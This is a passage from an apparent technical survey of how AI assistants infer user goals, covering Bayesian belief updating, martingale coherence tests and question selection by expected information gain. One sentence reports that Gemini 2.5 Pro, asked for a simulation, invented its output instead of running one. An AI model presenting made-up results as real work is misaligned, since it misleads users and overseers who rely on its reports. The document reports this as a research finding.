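Milli and Dragan prove that misreading a literal human as pedagogic is never better than misreading a pedagogic human as literal. Write $U_{PL}$ for the shared payoff when the human is pedagogic and the robot is literal, and label the other pairs the same way, with the human first. In any game with a shared payoff, which includes every assistance game,

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}.$$

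The three inequalities follow from the definitions. The first holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human. The second holds because the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human when facing a literal robot. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to the literal human. Teaching helps when the robot assumes the human is teaching, as the paperclip example showed, but a robot that makes this assumption wrongly does worst of all.

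The researchers then used demonstrations from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a two-point penalty. In the literal condition, participants scored points only for their own moves. In the pedagogic condition, they knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's score would be added to theirs. A pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than a literal robot did with pedagogic people, as the proof predicts. More surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, though not significantly.

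One reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the people who were trying to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. This explains only part of the gap, and Milli and Dragan suspect that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified. A mixed model predicted the demonstrations much better, but giving it to the pedagogic robot didn't improve the robot's inferences.

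CLIPS is closer to the literal end than its label "pragmatic" might suggest. Its speaker describes a random part of the plan instead of choosing the words that would best distinguish the true goal from the others. A language model's scores are harder to classify because its training text contains both literal and pedagogic speakers. Adding a pedagogic layer to those scores could count the same helpfulness twice. The choice between a literal and a pedagogic speaker also affects whether an assistant stays open to correction, which Lazarski and Fisac's 2026 work on pragmatic assistants addresses.

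Suppose only B and C remain in the photo example, with odds of three to two, and the user says, "Get rid of the duplicates." A literal speaker who wants everything gone might start with the duplicates, so the likelihoods might be 0.8 under B and 0.4 under C. An assistant that assumes a literal speaker then puts 75% on B. A pedagogic speaker who wanted everything gone would have said so, which might make the likelihoods 0.9 and 0.02, and an assistant that assumes a pedagogic speaker puts 98.5% on B. An assistant that wrongly assumes a literal speaker may ask an unnecessary question, while one that wrongly assumes a pedagogic speaker removes the duplicates and stops, leaving the phone nearly as full as before.

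## Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule or by prompt

Most of the systems described so far update beliefs in an explicit layer. A simpler design, called *in-context updating*, omits this layer. The assistant puts the whole conversation in the prompt, has the model output a probability for each goal, and uses these probabilities as its new belief. The explicit layer would be redundant if these probabilities already matched the ones Bayes' rule would give.

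### Two routes to a belief

Suppose the photo user answers "no" to the question "Will you want to look at these photos again?" A system can get a belief from the same language model by two routes. Going *goal first*, it takes the prior on each goal, prompts the model for the probability of "no" under each one, and applies Bayes' rule. Going *answer first*, it prompts for the probability that an unknown user would answer "no", then adds the answer to the prompt and asks for the probabilities of the goals. In a coherent probability model the two routes describe one joint distribution over goals $g$ and answers $y$, so they have to agree:

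$$P(g)\,P(y \mid g) = P(y)\,P(g \mid y).$$

A language model produces these four terms in response to four different prompts, and its training doesn't force the two products to match. Its one-off probability estimates are incoherent, so there is little reason to expect the products to match.

This invented example uses the same priors and likelihoods as before, so "no" has a probability of 0.05 under A and B and 0.9 under C. For an unknown user, the model assigns "no" a probability of 0.3. With a "yes" in the prompt, it assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. With a "no", it assigns them 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, perhaps because its training favours cautious advice. Each cell in the table below gives the joint probability of a goal and an answer.

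| | Goal first, "yes" | Goal first, "no" | Answer first, "yes" | Answer first, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: archive | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.490 | 0.135 |
| B: duplicates | 0.285 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.045 |
| C: delete all | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.035 | 0.120 |
| Total | 0.780 | 0.220 | 0.700 | 0.300 |

After a "no", the probability of deletion is 82% by the goal-first route (0.180 out of 0.220) and 40% by the answer-first route. With the payoffs given earlier, an assistant that had to act at once would remove duplicates if it used the goal-first belief and archive if it used the answer-first one. A system that mixed the two routes, averaging the answer-first beliefs to get its prior and then applying the goal-first likelihoods, would put 77% on deletion.

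So there is no single belief in the model to read off, and the designer has to choose a route. CLIPS and BED-LLM start from the goal. One reason to do this is that "How would someone who wants everything deleted answer this?" is a small, concrete question, whereas inferring the goal from the answer also requires judging how common each goal is. LAIP, the inverse-planning system described earlier, did far better starting from the goal than when GPT-4o named the preference directly. Starting from the goal also lets the designer replace the model's prior with survey data. One advantage of starting from the answer is that the model reads the whole conversation, including details that a one-line description of a goal leaves out.

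### The martingale test

The table also shows a way to catch an incoherent belief without knowing what the user wants. Averaging the belief over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, has to return the belief held before the question:

$$\sum_y P(y)\,P(g \mid y) = P(g).$$

On the answer-first route, the model's own numbers give archiving an average probability of $0.7 \times 0.70 + 0.3 \times 0.45 = 0.625$ after one more answer, but the model's prior was 0.5. Coherent beliefs form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value, so these numbers are not coherent.

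Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned the idea into a test of a model's predictions. Take a coin with an unknown bias and a uniform prior. After one head, a Bayesian predicts heads with probability 2/3. Suppose the Bayesian samples the next flip from that prediction and updates on it. The prediction moves to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and to 1/2 with probability 1/3, and the average is 2/3 again. Self-generated data carries no news, so it should not shift the prediction on average. Writing $Z_{1:n}$ for the observed data, the requirement is

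$$P(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_{1:n}) = P(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_{1:n}),$$

where the model generates everything between observation $n$ and observation $n+k$. This version assumes that the order of the data carries no information. That holds for coin flips but not for conversation, where the fifth remark may well differ in kind from the next one. The version about goals needs no such assumption.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. When the models saw 50 coin flips and generated 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, they often fell outside that range. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the Bayesian range in the main comparison, and GPT-3.5 did so under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed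 on a simple verbal task about patients with a symptom and a disease.

A model that predicted 50% regardless of the flips would pass the martingale test, so Falck and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate as data accumulated. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. They suggest that instruction training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 in the coin-flip experiments, which is consistent with CLIPS's reason for using base models.

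All of these models are now old, and the data were deliberately simple. The test is still useful, but an explicit layer passes it by construction. In the goal-first columns of the table, the average belief in archiving is exactly 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the likelihoods were nonsense. Passing shows that a belief is consistent, but it doesn't show whether the assistant has understood the user.

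He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the same principle to models that reason at length. A judge model scored the belief expressed at the start of the output, $b_{\text{prior}}$, and at the end, and the researchers fitted

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon,$$

where $\Delta b$ is the change. For a Bayesian, $\beta_1$ is zero, because the starting belief can't predict the direction of the update. He and colleagues found widespread violations in forecasting, contested value questions and reviews of academic papers, with models moving further towards whatever they had favoured at the start. The tendency went with lower accuracy where the truth was known. Random noise in the judge's scores would push the slope below zero, so it can't explain the finding. A judge that reads longer arguments as more confident could explain part of it, although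 the results were consistent across several judges.

For an assistant, this would mean that thinking longer about the request "Clear the old photos off my phone" could make it more confident that the user wants the photos archived, even though the user has said nothing more.

### What changed with newer models

Several studies compared language models' belief updates with exact Bayesian answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that updates in repeated games were close to Bayesian at first but got worse as the interaction went on. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, updated its beliefs too little in later rounds. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models still departed from Bayes' rule even when the prompt told them to follow it.

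*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) shows a different kind of failure, in a test on film ratings. It gave seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters a user's ratings of 50 films, one at a time. The user belonged to one of four types, and the models had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. The error scale runs from 0, a perfect match with the exact Bayesian distribution, to 100, the worst possible. From the smallest Llama to the largest, the error on the user's type fell from 61 to 45, but the error on the predicted rating rose from 28 to 53. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, which saw only each type's average rating per film, while the exact method used the full distribution. Even so, identifying the user's type more accurately did not reliably lead to better predictions. Ordinary code can easily calculate the predicted rating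 from the probabilities of the types, using a weighted average.

Taking part in the conversation also changed the result. Samanta and colleagues tested seven models on a medical task, either giving them a patient's symptoms to read or having them discuss the symptoms with a simulated patient who reported accurately. For five models, the discussion lowered the final probability on the correct level of urgency by 0.05 to 0.17. The evidence was the same in both cases, so a belief based on a transcript can depend on what the assistant said in it.

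None of those seven models was trained to reason at length before answering, which makes a large difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models with their reasoning modes on and off. In one task, Twenty Questions about animals, the model judged how well each candidate fitted all the answers so far, and the researchers compared the result with the product of its judgments on single answers. This is close to comparing the two routes above. The other task, ProteinWorld, used invented proteins and experiments, and the prompt stated the prior and every likelihood.

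With reasoning off, no model updated accurately. In both Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld, the final probability the models gave the true answer was over 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian agent choosing its own questions or experiments. With reasoning on, the open model Gemma 4 31B matched the exact agent in the simple version of ProteinWorld, where the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes, and stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions in Twenty Questions. In a harder version of ProteinWorld, where the likelihoods have no closed formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer called for a simulation, but the model made up the output instead of running one. When given a Python environment, it wrote and ran the simulation and matched the exact agent.

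Filbry and colleagues report that beliefs updated entirely by the model led to comparable performance, and conclude that the strict outer structure of systems like BED-LLM may no longer be necessary. This is the strongest evidence so far against the explicit layer, but it doesn't settle whether preference inference needs one. ProteinWorld provides every likelihood, so it tests whether a model can carry out Bayes' rule. With people, the hard part is knowing how likely someone is to say "I need the space today" under each goal, and no prompt contains that number. Also, a model that writes code to multiply priors by likelihoods is still using an explicit layer, possibly a different one each time.

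### Keeping inference outside: a game of hidden roles

Reasoning takes a lot of computation, and a model small enough to answer quickly may not keep its benefits. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* using Avalon, a game in which four good players try to identify two evil ones. Players send small parties on quests, and an evil member can secretly make a quest fail.

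One of the paper's examples can be solved by logic alone. Two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on a quest and fail, and then Carol and Dave do the same. Each pair must contain one evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, is good. Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to work this out.

Their agent, GRAIL, keeps its beliefs about the players in a factor graph, a network that links the unknown roles to the events and rules of the game. One factor gives probability zero to any assignment of roles without exactly two evil players. Others use a small neural network, fitted to the moves, but not the talk, in over 100,000 logged games, to estimate how suspicious each player's parties, votes and quests are. The language model judges from the chat whether suspicion of a player should be higher, lower or the same. Code turns that word into a prior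 of $0.5+\beta$, $0.5-\beta$ or $0.5$, with $\beta$ close to zero early in the game. Rahimirad and colleagues used words because language models often handle numbers badly. The model's input also includes the current belief, so some game events may count twice.

Against four kinds of evil team, GRAIL with GPT-4.1 won 60 of 80 games (75%), and the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 won 57 of 80 (71%). The two were about equally good, but GRAIL produced less than a tenth as much text. GRAIL's advantage was clearer with small models. In a separate test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama using only the graph, without the chat, still won 75% of its games, whereas the language model's judgments alone became much less useful as the model shrank.

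Three copies of an agent also joined one human to play against two human opponents. Teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games (67%) and teams with OpenAI's o4-mini won 4 of 15 (27%), a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). DeepSeek-R1, the stronger rival in the earlier games, was too slow and unreliable to take part.

Avalon suits explicit inference unusually well. A player on the good side has only ten possible pairs of opponents to consider, the rules are exact, and thousands of past games show how evil players behave. The designer of a photo assistant, by contrast, has no complete list of the goals a user might have and may have no such records. GRAIL shows that inference done outside the language model can make up for a weak model when someone can write down the structure of the problem.

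### Training a model on a Bayesian's guesses

Another way to get fast updates is to train the model to make them. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) set up a task with five rounds. In each round, an assistant sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, stops and price, and recommends one. The simulated user then reveals which flight they prefer. For each feature, a user can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which gives 624 possible users.

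Exact inference is easy with so few candidates. The Bayesian assistant starts with equal probability on all 624 and, after each choice, keeps only those compatible with it. The researchers tested every assistant on 100 new sets of flights after each round. They also trained three small models to imitate example conversations. In some of these, the assistant always recommended the correct flight, while in others it recommended the Bayesian assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in early rounds.

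| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most untrained models learned little after the first round. Prompting them to reason step by step, using purely numerical descriptions, or running 30 rounds instead of five made no meaningful difference. These models predate the reasoning models in Filbry and colleagues' tests, so the upper rows are poor evidence of what a current model would do.

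Models learned better from training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses, some of which were wrong, than from training on the correct answers. A likely reason is that early in a conversation, the correct flight depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed, so a model trained to name it is partly learning noise. The Bayesian guess depends only on the evidence so far, which is what the model needs to learn to use. Models trained on these guesses agreed with the Bayesian assistant about 80% of the time.

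The skill also carried over to other tasks without further training. Gemma's final-round accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on real products in a simulated web shop. Training on correct answers instead gave 53% and 61%. The web shop is the most important test here because nobody had written a list of possible preferences for it. However, models trained directly on shopping data did better.

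With 500 human users, untrained models did well from the start, probably because many people like cheap flights. Only the trained models improved over the rounds, and they beat the exact Bayesian assistant. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that trained models handle noise better. The comparison is partly unfair to Bayes' rule, though. People's choices sometimes contradicted their stated preferences, and an assistant that keeps only the candidate preferences compatible with every choice can permanently rule out the right one after a single careless choice. A softer likelihood, such as the Boltzmann model, and a prior that favours cheap flights would have made a stronger baseline.

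### Training a model to write its belief down

In the flight task, the assistant never has to choose what to ask. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to do that too, by imitating a Bayesian teacher. Their teacher is *variational*, which means that it restricts its belief $q$ to a simple family of distributions and looks for the best member. After answer $y_t$ to question $a_t$, it maximises

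$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(y_t \mid \theta, a_t)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,q_{t-1}(\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the hidden fact and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution lies from another. The left-hand term rewards beliefs that explain the answer, and the right-hand term penalises moving away from the previous belief. If the family is wide enough, the best $q$ is exactly what Bayes' rule gives. The teacher then asks the question with the highest expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that its answer would bring.

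The training conversations came in two forms. One contained only the teacher's questions and final decision. The other also included the teacher's belief before each action, so the student learned to write the belief and then act.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on actions only | Trained on beliefs and actions | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden circuits fully decoded with 18 questions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
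| User's best unseen film recommended after 10 questions | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Average guesses to find one of 40 words | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

In the circuit task, the answers are entries in the table that the student has to report, so writing out the belief made almost no difference. The film task is closer to preference inference, because the user has hidden weights on eight attributes and answers questions about which of two films they prefer. The student trained on actions alone asked fairly useful questions but couldn't turn the answers into a recommendation. When the researchers applied exact inference to its transcripts, they recovered much of the teacher's success.

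A better teacher didn't always produce a better student. On circuits, replacing the variational belief with an exact one lowered the action-only student's success rate by 28 percentage points, possibly because the exact teacher's choices among equally good questions were harder to predict. Students taught by a Llama 70B learned to produce well-formed conversations but hardly ever succeeded.

Unlike Qiu and colleagues, Li and colleagues found no transfer. A student trained on two of the tasks did no better on the third than an untrained model. The two results may be compatible, because flights, hotels and shop products all involve choosing among described options, while circuits, films and words require quite different calculations. Each condition used only one training run, and the simulated respondents followed fixed rules, so the exact gaps should be treated with some caution.

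### The price of each method

The usual arguments for trained updating are that it can take less compute than an explicit layer and that it needs no list of goals at run time. An explicit layer with 20 candidate goals has to score every new remark 20 times, while a trained model reads the remark once. Training still depends on such a list, however. Qiu and colleagues' teacher needed all 624 users, and the teacher in the circuit and film tasks needed a full set of hypotheses and a likelihood for each. Someone had to write these down for at least one task, and the web shop is the main evidence that the skill extends to a task where nobody could. GRAIL's short outputs show that an explicit layer doesn't always take more compute. The comparison depends on whether the alternative is a small trained model or a large one that writes pages of reasoning.

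The trained model's biggest disadvantage is that it is harder to inspect. Suppose the photo assistant deletes everything and the user wants to know why. With an explicit layer, a designer can look up the belief before the deletion, find the remark that raised the probability of goal C, and check whether the likelihood or the prior was at fault. The designer can change the prior by editing a number. In a trained model, the prior, likelihood and multiplication are all spread through the weights, so correcting one may require new training data and may alter the others. The designer also can't see when a remark is improbable under every listed goal, which would be a warning sign in the explicit layer.

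Designers can still prompt a trained model to state its belief, but the model may not act on what it states. Qiu and colleagues had their models rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, then used ordinary code to choose a flight from those ratings. These choices were generally better than the models' own recommendations. The models had not fully used the information in their stated beliefs when making recommendations, so someone reading those beliefs would have overestimated how well the models were choosing.

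Training a model to write its belief before acting narrows this gap. In Li and colleagues' film task, the student almost always recommended the film with the highest score on its own written list. That agreement is encouraging, but altering the list and checking whether the recommendation changes to match would be a more direct test. A readable belief can also be wrong. In about 2% of the word games, the student mistakenly dropped the secret word from its list and then repeated one guess until it ran out of turns. The list included no measure of uncertainty that could have flagged the error.

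A belief held only in a conversation's context is also lost when the conversation ends. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating passing different thresholds, and checked whether anyone accepting the models' odds could be led into a set of bets that would lose money whatever happened. Within one conversation, such bets existed in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one case out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Across separate conversations, the rate was above 50% for nearly every combination of model and rule. An assistant that updates only in context could therefore reach a different belief from the same evidence when a user returns. For this reason, and so that people can check intermediate results, Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of the belief even when the model does the updating itself.

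## Choosing which question to ask

An explicit belief also helps the assistant choose what to ask next. For each candidate question, ordinary code can work out how the belief would change after each possible answer. The assistant can then ask the question with the largest expected change.

### Expected information gain

The usual measure of that effect is *expected information gain*, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. It is based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits:

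$$H(G) = -\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g).$$

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin. In the photo example, the prior of 0.5 on A (archive), 0.3 on B (remove duplicates) and 0.2 on C (delete all) has an entropy of 1.49 bits. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the entropy of the goal now, minus its average entropy after the answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(G) - \sum_y P(y\mid q)\,H(G\mid y,q).$$

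This formula requires a new belief for every possible answer. A more convenient form uses only the predicted answers. Writing out the entropies gives

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = \sum_{g,y} P(g)\,P(y\mid g,q)\,\log_2\frac{P(g\mid y,q)}{P(g)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction equals $P(y\mid g,q)/P(y\mid q)$. Splitting its logarithm into two parts gives

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(Y\mid q) - \sum_g P(g)\,H(Y\mid g,q).$$

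The gain is therefore the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy of the answer once the goal is known. The subtraction removes uncertainty about the answer that doesn't come from uncertainty about the goal.

A user asked "Should anything be permanently deleted?" might say "yes" with probability 0.05 under A, 0.9 under B and 0.95 under C. The overall probability of "yes" is then $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.485$, so the answer is almost as unpredictable as a fair coin flip and has an entropy of about 1 bit. Once the goal is known, the entropy is 0.29 bits under A and C and 0.47 under B, for a weighted average of 0.34. The gain is the difference, about 0.66 bits. The table compares this question with three others, again with invented probabilities.

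| Question | Probability of "yes" under A, B, C | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the goal is known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should anything be permanently deleted? | 0.05, 0.9, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Will you want to look at these photos again? | 0.95, 0.95, 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Did you take most of them on holiday? | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Are the photos on this phone? | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

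The holiday question has a gain of zero, although its answer is almost exactly as hard to predict as the answer about deletion. An assistant that chose the question with the least predictable answer would ask about holidays, because that answer is less predictable by under a thousandth of a bit.

The gains also change as the conversation goes on. If the user answers "yes" to the question about deletion, the belief becomes 5% on A, 56% on B and 39% on C. Asking whether the user will want to look at the photos again is then worth 0.60 bits instead of 0.44, because it distinguishes the two goals that remain likely. If the user answers "no", A rises to 92% and the same question is worth only 0.06 bits.

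All of this assumes that the user answers. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) weights the gain by the probability of a response. Suppose only 60% of users would answer the question about deletion, but everyone would answer the one about looking at the photos again. The weighted gain of the deletion question falls to 0.39 bits, and the assistant should ask the other question.

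### Letting the language model choose

The simplest way to choose questions is to let a language model pick them, without calculating any gain. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, prompted GPT-4 to ask people informative questions that were easy to answer, an approach they called GATE (generative active task elicitation). After five minutes of questions, GPT-4 used the transcript to predict the person's judgments on new cases. One version asked open-ended questions, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third invented examples for the person to judge.

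The experiments covered which articles people wanted to read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. The 388 participants either used one of the three versions of GATE or supplied their preferences more conventionally, by writing a paragraph or labelling existing articles. GATE's transcripts often led to more accurate predictions than the conventional methods. Participants reported that GATE took less effort and raised points they hadn't thought of.

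These experiments were preregistered and used real people, so they are good evidence that a prompted model can be a useful interviewer. They don't show that it chooses its questions well, because they didn't compare its questions with ones chosen by a calculation.

### Splitting a list of products

The web-shopping system by Piriyakulkij and colleagues uses a simple version of that calculation. GPT-4 proposes eight yes-or-no questions about ten products of one type, such as phone cases or HDMI cables. It also marks each product as 1 or 0 according to whether it fits each answer. The system uses these marks to pick the question that should leave the least uncertainty about which product the shopper wants.

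If each product allows only one answer, the answer's average entropy is zero once the goal is known, so the gain equals the entropy of the answer. The best question then splits the remaining products as evenly as possible. A question whose answer is yes for five of the ten products gains one bit, while one whose answer is yes for only two gains 0.72. Finding one product among ten takes 3.3 bits, so even the best yes-or-no questions would often need a fourth round.

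Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on 150 shopping tasks, with GPT-4 also playing the shopper. They compared it with GPT-4 prompted to act as a seller and with ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before it asks. All three systems used the same rule to pick a product at the end, so only the questions differed. With two or more questions, the system that chose its questions by calculation found the target more often than the other two, and it did better after three questions than they did after four. It also did better on a score that gave partial credit for similar products.

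If the system proposed only one question at a time, it would be the same as the prompted seller. Its advantage therefore comes from comparing several questions, which suggests that GPT-4 could write good questions more reliably than recognise them. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) reports the same benefit in a web-shopping task, again with a language model as the likelihood.

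The 0-or-1 verdicts are reasonable for a question like "Do you need a cable longer than two metres?" They work less well for "Do you like simple designs?" because two buyers of the same cable could answer it differently.

### OPEN and its study with people

OPEN, the news system by Handa and colleagues, allows for such differences. It asks which of two hypothetical articles a reader would prefer. If $\theta$ stands for the reader's weights on the ten features, the probability of picking article $a$ over article $b$ is

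$$P(a \succ b \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\theta\cdot(\phi(a)-\phi(b))\big)},$$

where $\phi$ lists each article's features. A reader who strongly prefers one article nearly always picks it, and one who likes both equally chooses at random. Each hypothetical article has two of the ten features, which allows 45 articles and 990 distinct comparisons. Code calculates the expected information gain of the possible comparisons over a sample of imagined readers and chooses the best. GPT-4 then turns the chosen comparison into an ordinary question with example articles.

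Handa and colleagues recruited 255 people and assigned about 40 to each of six combinations of questioner and predictor. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between the two real *New York Times* articles in each of 15 pairs. The score measured how much the predictions improved over the conversation, with more credit for early improvement.

The full system did best. Three comparisons help to show why:

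- When OPEN's Bayesian model made the predictions, comparisons chosen by information gain scored higher than comparisons written by GPT-4.
- When OPEN chose the questions, its Bayesian model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same kind of conversation.
- When participants saw only feature lists, without GPT-4's wording, the predictions were significantly worse.

The comparison of questioners is the most relevant result here, because it used real people and the same predictor throughout, and calculated questions helped. But it covers only questions with two options. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions did far better than either kind of two-option question. The full OPEN system beat those open-ended questions, but it used a different predictor, so that result doesn't show that its questions were better.

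Open-ended answers may contain more information than a choice between two articles, but OPEN has no likelihood for them. Some participants also complained about GPT-4's open-ended questions. One said GPT-4 kept repeating itself, and another felt it had its own "agenda".

Handa and colleagues' study also casts doubt on simply asking people what matters to them. Participants ranked the ten features by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN learned.

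### Searching for the best item

An assistant that only has to recommend something doesn't need to know everything about the user's tastes. For example, it doesn't need to know which of two terrible films the user would hate more. Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024) built PEBOL on this idea in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*.

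PEBOL keeps a separate belief about how much the user would like each item, from 0 to 1. Each belief is a Beta distribution, which GOOD also uses for win rates, and starts out uniform. At each turn, PEBOL selects one item and prompts a language model to write a question from the item's description. One selection rule, Thompson sampling, draws a random value from each item's belief and picks the item with the highest draw. Another, upper confidence bound, picks the item whose value could plausibly be highest. Both rules favour items with a high expected value or high uncertainty.

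A small language model then estimates how well each item fits the answer. Suppose the user says "yes" to a children's film, and the model gives a probability of 0.95 that *The Lion King* is a children's film and 0.05 that *Titanic* is. PEBOL adds these probabilities to the items' success counts, and adds the remainders, 0.05 and 0.95, to their failure counts. The expected value of *The Lion King* rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and that of *Titanic* falls from 0.5 to 0.35.

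In simulated conversations, PEBOL reached a score of up to 0.27 after ten turns, while the best of the prompted GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro systems reached 0.17. The score is 1 if the right item is ranked first in the recommendations, 1/2 if it is second, and so on, with 0 for anything outside the top ten. Austin and colleagues suggest that prompted models tend to ask too much about preferences the user has already revealed. In one conversation they chose as an illustration, GPT-3.5 asked the same question twice in a row.

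### How BED-LLM chooses

PEBOL and the shopping system both need a list of items. BED-LLM, by Choudhury and colleagues, works without one. In Twenty Questions, it repeats these steps at every turn:

1. **Sample goals.** A language model writes a varied list of things that could be the target, given the answers so far. BED-LLM aims for at least 15.
2. **Filter them.** For each goal and each earlier question, the model gives the probability of the answer that the system actually received. If any of these probabilities is below 0.2, the code discards the goal. Goals from the previous turn stay if they fit the latest answer.
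3. **Weight them equally.** The $N$ surviving goals each get a probability of $1/N$.
4. **Propose questions.** The model writes 15 candidate questions that should divide the surviving goals into roughly equal groups.
5. **Estimate the gains.** For each question, the model gives the probability of every answer $y$ under every goal $g_n$, and code computes
$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(q) = H\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y\mid g_n,q)\right] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big[p(y\mid g_n,q)\big].$$
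6. **Ask** the question with the highest estimate.

Step 5 uses the formula derived earlier, but averages over sampled goals instead of over the prior. With 15 goals and 15 questions, it needs 225 sets of answer probabilities. In the one game where Choudhury and colleagues checked, ten sampled goals were enough to rank five candidate questions correctly.

Sampling goals as a list matters because separate samples are too similar. When Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 separate guesses about a famous person, most named one of a few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. The filter matters because models don't reliably account for earlier answers. GPT-4o-mini still proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after earlier answers had established that the person was male and linked to civil rights.

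The filter is much cruder than Bayes' rule. Suppose the photo user answers "no" to "Should anything be permanently deleted?" That answer has a probability of 0.1 under B and 0.05 under C, so the filter removes both and leaves archiving at 100%, while Bayes' rule leaves it at 92%. As with the 0-or-1 verdicts, one misread question can rule out the right goal for good, because BED-LLM keeps checking new candidates against the mistaken answer.

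The filter does help prevent repetition. Suppose the user answers "yes" to the question about deletion. If the system uses Bayes' rule and treats a second answer to the same question as new evidence, it calculates an expected gain of 0.15 bits from repeating the question, even though the user would almost certainly say "yes" again. With BED-LLM's filter, only B and C remain, at equal weight, and the expected gain from repeating the question is less than 0.01 bits.

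Choudhury and colleagues found that including the conversation in the prompt that scores answers lowered success in 13 of 15 comparisons, even though it should also discourage repeated questions. In Twenty Questions, the target determines the answers, so earlier exchanges are mainly a distraction. They may be less distracting when a user's answers depend on what the assistant has just proposed.

### What the parts of BED-LLM contribute

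Choudhury and colleagues tested the system with six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. The model asking the questions was given only the category. Another copy of it, or sometimes a different model, was given the target and answered the questions. The 2026 revision also tests versions of BED-LLM with one part changed. The table shows the percentage of targets identified when GPT-4o asked the questions, and the average over all six models and three categories.

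| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things | Average, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 | 71 |
| Entropy of the answer only | 88 | 64 | 49 | 58 |
| Even split, assuming one answer per goal | 83 | 63 | 40 | 55 |
| Reverse factorisation (answer first) | 70 | 55 | 26 | 42 |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 62 | 63 | 49 | 40 |
| Model picks from the candidate questions | 70 | 50 | 42 | 39 |
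| Plain prompting | 45 | 45 | 34 | 30 |
| In-context beliefs, without the filter | 25 | 52 | 19 | 27 |

BED-LLM came first in all 18 combinations of model and category, on average 40 percentage points above plain prompting.

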